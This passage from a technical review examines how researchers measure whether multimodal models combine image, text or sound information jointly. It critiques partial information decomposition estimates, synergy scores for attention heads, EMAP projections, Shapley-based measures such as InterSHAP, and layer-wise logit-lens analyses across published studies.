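The feature follows the same rule in every row. A dataset of accurately captioned photographs is close to the bottom row, so a strictly conjunctive feature would look highly redundant there. Researchers need mismatched pairs, which the two-by-two design includes, to see what the feature does when the inputs disagree.

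### Other ways to define redundancy

The definition by Bertschinger and colleagues is one of many. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare a range of them and show that, for two inputs, every decomposition without negative terms lies on a single line. Moving along it takes the same amount from each unique term and adds it to both redundancy and synergy. For the AND gate, the difference S − R is always 0.189 bits, but the individual terms vary widely:

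| Definition | Redundancy | Unique to each input | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues; minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

Hi-Fi began as a method for ranking the importance of features in a dataset. It assumes as little overlap as the equations allow, while minimum mutual information assumes as much as possible by treating everything the weaker input provides as redundant.

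Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends defensible for the AND gate, since the three measured quantities don't determine whether the 0.311 bits from the image are the same information as the 0.311 bits from the text. They illustrate the disagreement with two noisy copies of a target bit, each wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, Hi-Fi assigns 0.211 bits of unique information to each copy. The definition by Bertschinger and colleagues assigns none to either, because both copies relate to the target in the same way.

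Researchers would like a decomposition to have no negative terms and to satisfy both Williams and Beer's original axioms and the identity property, which says that if the target is the pair of two inputs, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. Earlier work proved that no measure can have all of these properties for three or more inputs. Researchers studying image, sound and text together therefore have to give up one of these properties or reduce the problem to two inputs.

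### Estimating the terms

For a table with a few rows, a computer can search all the allowed pairings. Images and texts have far too many possible values for that. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, introduced two estimators that made the method practical for multimodal data. One, CVX, solves the search exactly by convex optimisation, but only if each input and the target have no more than about a hundred values. The other, BATCH, is an approximation for long vectors:

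1. Take a batch of m examples. For every possible answer, two small neural networks score how strongly each of the m images goes with each of the m texts.
2. Rescale the rows and columns of each m-by-m table repeatedly until the table matches the fixed relations between each input and the answer.
3. Adjust the networks to reduce the information that image and text jointly provide, and repeat with another batch.
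4. Subtract the minimum from the real joint information to get the synergy. The other terms follow from the three equations.

Both estimators reproduced the exact values for AND, OR and XOR, but this was an easy test because each input had only two values. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Liang co-wrote, describes existing methods as computationally demanding and inaccurate for continuous inputs with many dimensions. It proposes converting the data to Gaussian distributions first.

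Xiu and colleagues adapted BATCH to vision-language models. The two inputs are the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and the target is the model's own choice among the answer options. They obtain the image-only and text-only answers by replacing the other modality with matched noise. They average the predicted probabilities to get the overall distribution of answers. Counting each model's top choice instead would turn complete uncertainty into a confident answer, because a tie always goes to the same option.

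The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a model that confidently gives wrong answers based on the text has just as much text-unique information as one that gives right answers.

### Twenty-six models on four benchmarks

Xiu and colleagues applied the method to 26 open models from 11 families, ranging from 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning; POPE, which has yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture; Reefknot, which covers relations between objects; and PMC-VQA, which covers medical images.

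Redundancy and image-unique information were small almost everywhere, except for substantial redundancy in POPE. Most of the variation was in the balance between synergy and text-unique information. MMBench and POPE, which Xiu and colleagues call synergy-driven, had a high share of synergy. Reefknot and PMC-VQA, which they call knowledge-driven, had less synergy and more text-unique information, and accuracy on them was typically 20 to 30 percent lower.

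Among the model families, InternVL2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had relatively high synergy ("fusion-centric"), while Gemma 3 and Cambrian had more text-unique information ("language-centric"). The families' relative positions were similar in both groups of benchmarks.

As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how much accuracy each model lost. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models:

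| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.400 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were clearly more accurate and lost more accuracy when the image was removed. The other two benchmarks support the contrast between the groups less strongly. Text-unique information correlates with accuracy more strongly on these two than on MMBench or POPE, but no more strongly than synergy does, and on Reefknot neither correlation is statistically significant.

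Some of the link between synergy and accuracy could come from how models format their answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if its first token was the right option letter, and older models such as InstructBLIP and Fuyu often replied in free text. If such a model also gives the option letters little probability, the method replaces its prediction with equal probabilities. The model would then have low accuracy and low synergy for the same reason, regardless of how it uses the image.

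Larger models in a family usually had a larger share of synergy on the synergy-driven benchmarks. In five families, each with two increases in size, synergy's share rose in nine of the ten steps, while the share of text-unique information rose in four. But the size of the gain in synergy predicted the gain in accuracy poorly. Qwen2.5-VL gained 1.3 points of accuracy from 3 to 7 billion parameters, while its synergy share fell by 6.3 points. InternVL2.5 gained 7.3 points of accuracy from 2 to 8 billion, and its synergy share rose by 36.8 points.

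### What "synergy" means when the question is missing

Without a readable question, the model can hardly choose an answer in the image-only run, and this has a large effect on the decomposition. If the image alone provides almost no information, the first equation forces both redundancy and image-unique information to be almost zero. The other two equations then give

- U_text = I(text; Y)
- S = I(image, text; Y) − I(text; Y)

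Synergy is then all the information about the answer that the image adds once the text is given. Suppose the question is "Is this photograph blurred?" All the evidence is in the image, but the model can't answer without the question, so the information counts as synergy. A high synergy value therefore shows that the image matters to the answer, but not that the model combined visual evidence with evidence in the text.

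This also makes the check by image removal less independent than it looks. Synergy in this form measures how much the answers depend on the image when the question is present, and lost accuracy measures how often that dependence determines whether the answer is right. We would expect the two to be correlated even if no model did anything more complex than use the image.

The choice of redundancy measure is less of a concern here. Van Santen and colleagues prove that all decompositions without negative terms agree when one input alone provides no information about the answer. Another definition would therefore change little on three of the four benchmarks. The definitions could still disagree on POPE, given the redundancy measured there.

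The same argument also bears on the objection that averaging all the embeddings of an image into one vector discards information about where things are and how they relate. Xiu and colleagues tested this by using the largest values or the last embedding instead of the average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, synergy on MMBench was 1.112 bits with all three methods, and for Gemma 3 4B it varied only from 0.167 to 0.173. But if the image-only information is close to zero, the minimum in step 4 is fixed at I(text; Y), however the estimator represents the image. We would expect stable results in that case, so they don't show that an averaged embedding preserves the relevant content.

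A further problem concerns the noise runs themselves. In the theory, the image-only distribution is the average of the model's answers over all the texts that accompany that image. A run with an unreadable question measures something else, and the difference can create information that isn't there. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give the formula for a single example:

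information from the image = Σ p(y given image) log₂ [p(y given image) / p̄(y)]

Here p̄ is the model's average answer with both inputs. Suppose a model says "yes" to every photograph when the question is noise, but its answers with both inputs are half "yes" and half "no". These image-only answers never vary, so they carry no information about the photographs, but the formula gives 1 bit.

If the text-only run has a similar default answer, this false information can appear as redundancy, which could explain part of the redundancy on POPE. Xiu and colleagues suggest that seeing an object and reading its name can each confirm that it is present, but the image-only run doesn't contain the name of the object the question asks about. Their example of the car and the window suggests the same problem, because the image-unique information ranged from 0 to 0.60 bits even though the image-only answers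 were completely undecided.

### A second analysis, and one that keeps the question

Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 20 models, adding the newer Qwen3-VL family and two benchmarks. MMStar, which is meant to require the image, joined MMBench and POPE in the high-synergy group. MMMU, with college-level questions from many subjects, joined the group with more text-unique information. The families kept their tendencies, as these results on MMBench illustrate:

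| Model | Synergy (bits) | Text-unique (bits) | Accuracy | Accuracy without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 1.47 | 0.29 | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.10 | 0.63 | 85.4% | 74.2% |
| Cambrian 8B | 0.05 | 1.47 | 71.6% | 68.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.15 | 1.78 | 84.1% | 83.2% |

Across the 20 models, total information barely correlated with the accuracy lost without the image (between −0.12 and 0.12). On the three high-synergy benchmarks, synergy correlated with that loss at about 0.8 or higher, so the split contains information that the total doesn't. But the second analysis uses the same estimator and the same kind of noise as the first, so it can't settle what the synergy term means.

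Some of the numbers are also doubtful. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit of information, but the four terms on POPE add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for Gemma 3 12B. On MMStar, Gemma 3 27B answered 56.7% of questions correctly with the image and 55.8% without it, although the benchmark's designers had tried to exclude questions that can be answered from the text alone. The model may have seen the questions in training, or the runs without images may have been faulty. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the exact values in bits.

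In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues studied three models that take video, sound and text. They kept the question in every run and replaced only the video or the sound with noise. They then decomposed the information that video and sound provide about the answer, given the question. Treating the text as a fixed condition leaves only two inputs, which avoids the contradictions among three-input measures.

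The test used questions about music videos. For those designed to need both sight and sound, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch, the results were:

| Model | Video-unique (bits) | Sound-unique (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Accuracy | Accuracy without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
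| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Redundancy was below 0.005 bits throughout. Unique visual information is the largest term here, although it never reached 0.03 bits in the vision-language analysis. This isn't a controlled comparison because the models and questions differ, but we would expect this difference if removing the question had made visual evidence count as synergy.

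A low synergy value can't show whether a model failed to combine its inputs or the question didn't require it to. Fang and colleagues conclude that these models integrate sight and sound poorly, which is possible. But removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points, so many of the questions may not have needed it in practice, or the models may have guessed.

In a separate experiment, they tested whether the decomposition helps training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 MMBench examples, giving triple weight to examples where the model seemed to combine image and text less than it could, and half weight to examples it seemed to answer from the text alone. Accuracy on MMStar reached 64.3%, compared with 62.0% for equal weights and 63.0% for weights based on a simpler comparison with and without the image. The 1.3-point difference from the simpler method has a 95% interval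 of 0.2 to 2.4 points, so the decomposition may add a little to simple image removal. With Gemma 3 12B, the same method lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%.

All these experiments need a short list of possible answers because the estimator requires a finite target, so they provide little evidence about how a model uses an image while it writes a description. Like any decomposition of this kind, the one used here describes statistical dependence between inputs and answers. Van Santen and colleagues stress that a claim about mechanism needs assumptions from outside the data.

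### Decomposing embeddings instead of answers

Choosing a different target avoids both the noise runs and the answer options. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) clusters a model's text, image and output embeddings separately. The text and image cluster numbers serve as the two inputs and the output cluster number as the target, so every variable has a limited number of values.

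They use iterative proportional fitting to find the pairing with the least joint information. The method starts with a table of probabilities for all combinations of clusters and rescales it until it has the required relations between each input and the target. It then builds a reference table in which every target cluster is equally likely for each pair of inputs, so the pair gives no information about the target. Finally, it searches for the allowed table closest to that reference and repeats the process. This takes much less computation than the exact solver by Liang and colleagues, whose worst-case computation grows with the cube of the table's size.

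From the result they compute a contribution score:

contribution of the image = U_image / (U_image + U_text)

On two general sets of questions about images, text contributed 54% to 61% in four models, and the image contributed the rest. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image contributed about 41% on one set. Xiu and colleagues included the same model family and found little image-unique information in any model. The two results are compatible because the first concerns clusters of embeddings, while Xiu and colleagues studied the choice of an answer.

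The score ignores redundancy and synergy, so it is unsuitable for finding joint or either-or dependence. For AND and OR gates with independent inputs, both unique terms are zero, so the score is 0/0. In practice, small estimation errors would determine the result. If the estimates were 0.002 and 0.001 bits, one modality would appear to contribute 67%. Amit and colleagues describe the AND gate as having some unique information, which would be true under a definition such as Hi-Fi but not under the one they adopt.

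Damaging an input can also raise its score. Adding noise to the images raised their average contribution from 42.6% to 44.9%, and scrambling the word order raised the text's contribution from 57.4% to 61.2%. Replacing the text with dummy text lowered its contribution, but only to 52.3%. A modality can therefore have a high score without providing anything useful for the task, as long as its embeddings and the output change together.

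### Synergy scores for attention heads

The same vocabulary appears in work on individual parts of a model. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, study why vision-language models mention things that aren't in the picture. For each attention head they record the output vector H in the four runs of the two-by-two design, using noise for whatever is missing. As before, H₁₀ is the image-only run and H₀₁ the text-only run. They compare the vectors with a similarity score that runs from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction:

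- visual = Sim(H₁₁, H₁₀) − Sim(H₁₁, H₀₀)
- language = Sim(H₁₁, H₀₁) − Sim(H₁₁, H₀₀)
- synergy score = 1 − Sim(H₁₁, H₁₀) − Sim(H₁₁, H₀₁) + Sim(H₁₁, H₀₀)

The authors state that the last quantity "is not the true synergy measure" and can be negative. They explain in an appendix that subtracting each input's information from the joint information subtracts the redundancy twice, so a true synergy measure would have to add it back once, which requires choosing a definition of redundancy. The score is therefore closer to synergy minus redundancy.

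It also has the form of the interaction term. The response here is how similar a head's output is to its output with both inputs, which is 1 in the full run. This gives it an advantage over true synergy, because it can tell AND from OR. Suppose a head produces one vector when it is "on" and a perpendicular vector when it is "off", so that their similarity is 0.5:

| Head | Visual | Language | Synergy score |
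|---|---|---|---|
| AND: on only with both inputs | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| OR: on with either input | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

But Qin and colleagues identify "synergy heads" mainly from the other two scores, and don't use this one. A head typically counts as a synergy head if its visual and language values are both positive and neither dominates. The ideal OR head meets these conditions, but the ideal AND head doesn't, because both its values are zero. So although the name suggests joint dependence, the rule favours heads for which either input is enough to bring the output close to its full value. Their "redundant heads" are heads that have little effect on the layer's output or hardly respond to the inputs. The term doesn't refer to information that image and text share.

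When models mentioned objects that weren't in the image, the balance between visual and language values in the synergy heads had shifted. The number of visual or language heads did not reliably predict these errors. To test whether the balance matters, Qin and colleagues rescaled what the synergy heads take from image tokens and from text tokens until the visual share reached a chosen target. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.0% to 36.9% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 27.2% to 23.3% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lowering the visual share could also make correct answers wrong. If the target was too high, captions got worse again and were sometimes ungrammatical.

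The intervention is good evidence that these heads affect what the model writes, and that the balance between the two inputs matters. But it changes the strength of both inputs in many heads at once, so it can't show whether any single head needs image and text together. The researchers could use the four recorded vectors to help answer that, by sorting the heads by the sign of the interaction and then disabling the positive and negative groups separately.

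## Measuring interaction in the whole prediction

A researcher can also test whether the model's final answer depends on the combination of image and text, or only on what each contributes separately. These tests need only the model's outputs, so researchers have run them on many models and datasets. The results are limited evidence about the features inside the model, because conjunctive features can produce an additive answer, and an interactive answer can come from single-modality features.

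### Taking the interaction out of the predictions

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). Researchers had usually compared a model that can combine modalities with a simpler one that can't, and credited any gain to interaction. EMAP uses a single trained model and removes the interaction from its scores:

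1. Take N image-text pairs and run the model on all N² combinations of image and text, including the mismatched ones.
2. Average the scores for each text over all images, and for each image over all texts. Call the average of all N² scores μ.
3. Replace the score f of each original pair, with text tᵢ and image vᵢ, by

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (average of f(tᵢ, v) over images v) + (average of f(t, vᵢ) over texts t) − μ

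4. Compare the accuracy of the new scores with that of the original ones.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text part and an image part has a lower squared error against the model's scores over the N² combinations. If accuracy falls when the sum replaces the model's scores, the model was using interaction to get answers right. The test takes a lot of computation, since 500 examples require 250,000 runs.

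If accuracy stays the same, however, the scores may still contain interaction. Suppose the output is an AND, and each input has the relevant content half the time. The average score is 0.5 for an image with the content and 0 for one without it. The same holds for texts, and μ is 0.25. With both inputs present, the projected score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. The table lists the scores for neither input, image only, text only and both:

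| Output | Original scores | Projected scores | Answers after a cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | All tied |

Accuracy falls only for XOR, because the projected scores reproduce every answer for AND and OR. Hessel and Lee note that additive scores can fit 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs, all except XOR and its opposite, XNOR.

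This depends on how common the content is. If each input has it in only 10% of cases, the projected AND score when both inputs have it is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, which falls below a threshold of 0.5. More complex tasks are also harder to fit with additive scores. Hessel and Lee tried over 5 million random functions of three yes-or-no variables in each modality, and additive scores fitted none of them perfectly.

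Comparing scores is more sensitive than comparing accuracy. With both inputs present, the original score is 0.25 higher than the projected score for AND and 0.25 lower for OR. In this evenly split case, the difference is a quarter of the interaction term and has the same sign.

### Where removing interaction hurts

Ordinary questions about images can have the form of XOR. Suppose one photograph shows a red car and a blue house, and another shows a blue car and a red house. The question asks for the colour of either the car or the house. For each photograph, the answer is "red" to one question and "blue" to the other, so neither the photograph nor the question alone makes one answer more likely.

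VQA 2.0, a benchmark of questions about photographs, pairs each question with two images for which the correct answers differ. Hessel and Lee tested LXMERT, an early vision-language model with attention between image and text. EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another balanced benchmark. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% and 18.1%, so each modality also helped on its own.

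The results were very different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced this way, such as judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures. EMAP hardly changed performance on six of them. On one sentiment task, a model that could use interactions reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a purely additive one. The first model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed the interactions from its predictions, so most of its advantage came from using each modality better separately. The model may still have computed ANDs and ORs that the accuracy test can't detect.

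Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022) used the same projection in *DIME* to explain single answers. They split a model's logits into the additive part and the remainder, then looked for the image regions and words that influenced each. For the question "What is the table made of?", the additive part of the answer "glass" relied on a bottle, a wine glass and the table, while the remainder relied only on the table. MultiViz, a visualisation tool by some of the same researchers, later combined such explanations with views of the model's internal features.

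### Dividing the credit between modalities

A Shapley value, from game theory, divides the result of a joint effort among its participants. It averages how much each participant adds over all the orders in which they could join. With two modalities there are only two orders. In the notation of the two-by-two design, the image's value is

φ_image = ½(f₁₀ − f₀₀) + ½(f₁₁ − f₀₁)

The formula gives the image ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 for an AND output and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 for an OR output. The text also gets 0.5 in both cases. The formula equals the image effect plus half the interaction term, so each modality gets half of whatever they produce jointly. For an additive output, each modality gets 1, so the split is again equal.

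In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) turn such values into a share for each modality. They estimate a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, add up the absolute values within each modality, and divide each sum by the total. They found CLIP fairly balanced, LXMERT more dependent on images, and versions of ALBEF more dependent on text. These shares can reveal that a model neglects one modality, but not whether it combines the two, because AND, OR and additive outputs can all give a 50:50 split.

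MM-SHAP has an advantage over tests based on accuracy because its Shapley values can reflect a change in the model's score even when the answer stays the same. For example, a model that correctly reports that a caption about a cat doesn't fit a photograph of a dog will probably still report a mismatch after the photograph is removed. Its accuracy doesn't change, so the image would seem unimportant in a test based on accuracy.

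### An interaction share without a sign

To measure interaction directly, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP. It uses the Shapley interaction index, which for two modalities is half the interaction term. The index counts once for each modality, and what remains of each Shapley value is the modality's separate effect. The score is therefore

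InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|image effect| + |text effect| + |interaction|)

The reported score loses the index's sign because the main, "global" version averages each quantity over the dataset and then takes absolute values. An AND scores 1/(0 + 0 + 1) = 100% and an OR scores 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 33%. But a score of 33% doesn't identify an OR, because a partly conjunctive output with values of 0, 1, 1 and 3 also gets 33%.

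The global version averages signed interactions, so opposite signs can cancel, and an even mix of AND and OR examples scores 0%. A "local" version computes the share for each example before averaging. This gives 67% for the same mix but still doesn't show the signs, so the signed interactions are also needed to identify the kind of dependence. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes a signed index for every pair of image patch and text token. A positive value means that the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means conflict or redundancy.

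Wenderoth and colleagues used InterSHAP to measure interaction on artificial XOR data and found 99.7% for the exact function and 98.0% for a trained network. A network trained on data with no meaningful information scored 57.8%, so InterSHAP measures how a model behaves, whether or not the interaction helps it. Scores on real medical data were lower, from 0.4% to 1.9% for classifying blood cells and from 1.2% to 12.3% for predictions about intensive-care patients.

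Interaction was low on average for blood cells but high for one rare type of immune-cell precursor, which made up 97 of 7,132 cells. For this type, the model's probability rose from 0.007 to 0.529, and InterSHAP attributed 0.45 of that rise to interaction. But much of this could come from the probability scale. If each of the two inputs supplied half the rise in the logit, with no interaction in the logit, either input alone would give a probability of about 0.08. The interaction in the probabilities would still be 0.529 − 0.082 − 0.082 + 0.007 = 0.37.

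### Small interactions from a model that multiplies

In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) avoided this problem by scoring the logarithm of the predicted risk. They studied 575 patients with brain tumours, using microscope images of tissue and measurements of gene activity. Four ways of combining the two inputs gave interaction shares of only 3.0% to 4.8%.

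One of the four designs multiplies image and gene values in every unit where they meet. It made the most accurate predictions, yet its interaction share was 3.7%. A product can be nearly additive if its factors vary little compared with their size. Suppose a unit computes (10 + x)(10 + y), where x and y go from 0 to 1 when the relevant content is present. The four possible values are 100, 110, 110 and 121. The separate effects are 10 each and the interaction is 1, or 4.8% of the total change of 21.

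The share depends strongly on the baseline, which is whatever replaces a missing input. For a design with attention between the inputs, Swift and colleagues measured 3.03% with the average embedding, 3.51% with another patient's data, and 12.13% with zeros. Their formula also differs slightly from the original, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. For outputs of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.05, the original formula gives 4.8% and theirs gives 2.3%.

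Training for interaction has raised its share only a little. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a training objective that rewards synergy raised the share from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a test of recognising humour, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on intensive-care data. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often a combined model is right when predictors that use only one modality are all wrong. Success on such examples doesn't prove interaction, because two pieces of weak evidence can add up to the right answer without interacting.

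### Twenty-three benchmarks

*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for vision-language models, covering 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. It used the majority vote of three versions of Cambrian-1, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The models were tested on each benchmark under four conditions: the original image-question pairs, the original image with another example's question, the original question with another example's image, and both replaced.

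Judged by overall accuracy, only four benchmarks required both inputs: MME, POPE, COCO and V*. On these, overall accuracy fell to about chance when either input was wrong. MME and POPE ask questions with opposite answers about the same image, which gives them the XOR-like form. On most of the other benchmarks, one input was often enough:

| Benchmark | Input that was correct | Accuracy above chance (points) |
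|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Image | 41 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | Question | 34.9 |
| GQA | Question | 26 |
| ScienceQA | Question | 17.5 |
| MMMU | Question | 11.4 |

The MMBench result seems to contradict Xiu and colleagues, who found high synergy and almost no image-unique information there. The main difference is probably that Xiu and colleagues replaced the answer options with noise along with the question. Madaan and colleagues must have kept the options, since a model couldn't score 41 points above chance without seeing them. Given the image and four options, a model can often pick the one that fits the image without knowing the question.

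Larger models didn't depend less on single inputs. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter version was more accurate overall and also did better with only the right image or only the right question. Qwen3-VL, a newer model, showed similar biases. In *MMGist* (2026), five recent models answered 51.2% of MMMU correctly when given only the questions.

These averages don't show that the models treat image and question as alternatives. If the image alone is enough for some questions and the text alone for others, both single-input conditions score above chance even if no example works like an OR. Checking this requires all four results for each question. Benchmark averages can also hide differences between types of question. On COCO, the text alone was of little use overall but worked well for questions about the relative positions of objects.

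### When image and text disagree

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (October 2026) tested the form of the combination more directly in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. For example, one photograph showed a blue sky and its passage described a grey one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees.

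They measured the logarithm of the odds between the two answers in four runs, always keeping the question: with both sources, the passage only, the image only, and neither. With e_text and e_image for the shifts that each source causes on its own, their main rule is

log-odds with both = β_text × e_text + β_image × e_image + log-odds with neither

The weights β are the same for all examples in a dataset. A competing rule adds an interaction term, β_int × e_text × e_image. The researchers fitted the rules on inputs with at most one damaged source and tested them on new examples with both damaged. The table shows the share of the variation in log-odds that each rule predicted, where 1 is perfect:

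| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add both, without weights | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add both, with weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Add both, with weights and an interaction term | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |

The interaction term improved the prediction by at most 0.001. For other kinds of damage, such as blacking out parts of the image, the same weights worked almost as well as weights fitted to that damage. This is good evidence that the models mostly add up conflicting evidence from the two sources.

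"Additive" here means a weighted sum. Without the weights, the interaction term of the two-by-two design would be zero, but that rule fits much worse. For example, if the passage alone shifts the log-odds by +5 and the image alone by −4, starting from 0, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.9, the log-odds with both sources are 3 − 3.6 = −0.6. The interaction across the four runs is then −0.6 − 5 + 4 + 0 = −1.6, because the presence of one source changes the weight of the other. If every run includes some passage and some image, as in EMAP, the scores are a plain sum with no interaction.

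The interaction term in the competing rule is also limited to one coefficient per model and dataset, so it would miss interactions that have different signs on different examples. The additive rule leaves 14% to 31% of the variation unexplained, and some of that could be interaction.

The study is also consistent with the large drops in performance that EMAP caused on VQA 2.0. In VQA 2.0 the text was the question, while Barua and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied two sources of evidence. A model can need the question and the image jointly to find an answer and still add up the evidence from a picture and a passage.

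### Additive answers from conjunctive features, and the reverse

Interactions inside a model can cancel. Suppose an AND feature and an OR feature each raise the same logit by 1 when active. The AND feature contributes 0, 0, 0 and 1 over the four runs, the OR feature contributes 0, 1, 1 and 1, and their sum is 0, 1, 1 and 2. The logit is therefore additive, although neither feature is. A conjunctive feature can also have no effect on the output, or be active on so few examples that it hardly changes a dataset-wide average.

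CLIP shows the reverse case, because its encoders have no conjunctive features but its score, u · v, multiplies the image vector by the text vector. If ū and v̄ are the averages of these vectors over the dataset, the part of the score that EMAP removes is

(u − ū) · (v − v̄)

The remaining score ranks the captions in the same order for every image, so CLIP could no longer match captions to images. Its ability to do so comes entirely from an interaction in the last step.

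### When the two levels disagree

If the results for the output and the features disagree, the first thing to check is whether both tests used the same comparison. They should treat the same part of the text as the second input, use the same baselines and examples, and measure the output in logits.

If a feature is conjunctive but the output is additive, the researcher can delete the feature in all four runs and recompute the output's interaction term. In the example with cancelling features, deleting the AND feature leaves logits of 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the interaction term changes from 0 to −1. The conjunctive feature therefore did affect the output, but another feature cancelled its contribution to the interaction. If deleting the feature doesn't change the interaction on examples where the feature is active, it probably contributes little joint information to this answer, though it may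 matter for others.

If the output has an interaction but none of the tested features do, the search has not yet found where the model combines the inputs. The model may do so in a later layer, through attention, or in features that the dictionary missed.

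## Locating the layers where modalities combine

If the answer depends jointly on image and text but no tested feature does, the next step is to repeat the measurement at every layer. Most studies find that the model transfers image content to the text in the middle layers. Their accounts of what happens afterwards seem to conflict, largely because the studies measure different things.

### Repeating the four runs at every layer

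A language model builds up its vectors by addition. Each attention step and each MLP adds its output to the vector it received. Let J be the interaction term of the vector at one token position, h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀. Because the steps add up, so do their interactions:

J after a layer = J before it + J of the attention output + J of the MLP output

J is zero at the input because each token carries only its own content. A particular attention step or MLP must therefore have added any later interaction, and this sum shows which one. The interaction then stays in the vector until a later step cancels it. A conjunctive latent at layer 25 may only reflect an interaction computed at layer 12, so the first layer with an interaction is more informative than the layer with the most conjunctive latents.

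Published layer-by-layer studies don't compute J. They track the answer or the flow of image content instead.

### The logit lens

To track the answer, researchers need a prediction from every layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate vector:

logits at layer ℓ = W · norm(h at layer ℓ)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are roughly those the model would output if it stopped at layer ℓ.

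The lens is weak in early layers because the model learned W for vectors from the last layer. An earlier layer may already contain the answer in directions that W doesn't decode. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared the lens with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained separately on each layer. On multiple-choice questions about images, the probe roughly matched the full model's accuracy from layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in InternVL2-8B and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. The lens matched the probe's accuracy only in later layers.

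A probe has the opposite weakness, because it can find information that the model never uses. Together, the two methods give a range of layers. The answer becomes available at about the layer where the probe succeeds, and the model has put it into its output format by the layer where the lens succeeds.

### Synergy across layers

Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to repeat their information decomposition at every layer, on MMBench's general questions and PMC-VQA's medical questions. They had planned to trace six of their 26 models, but the lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The results therefore cover only InternVL3-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

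Xiu and colleagues describe three phases. Information about the answer first appears in the middle-to-late layers, where synergy often reaches a peak. Text-unique information then builds up until the second-to-last layer. In the last layer, text-unique information drops sharply and synergy jumps, which they interpret as a decisive fusion of the modalities. InternVL3-2B is an exception because its text-unique information doesn't drop at the end.

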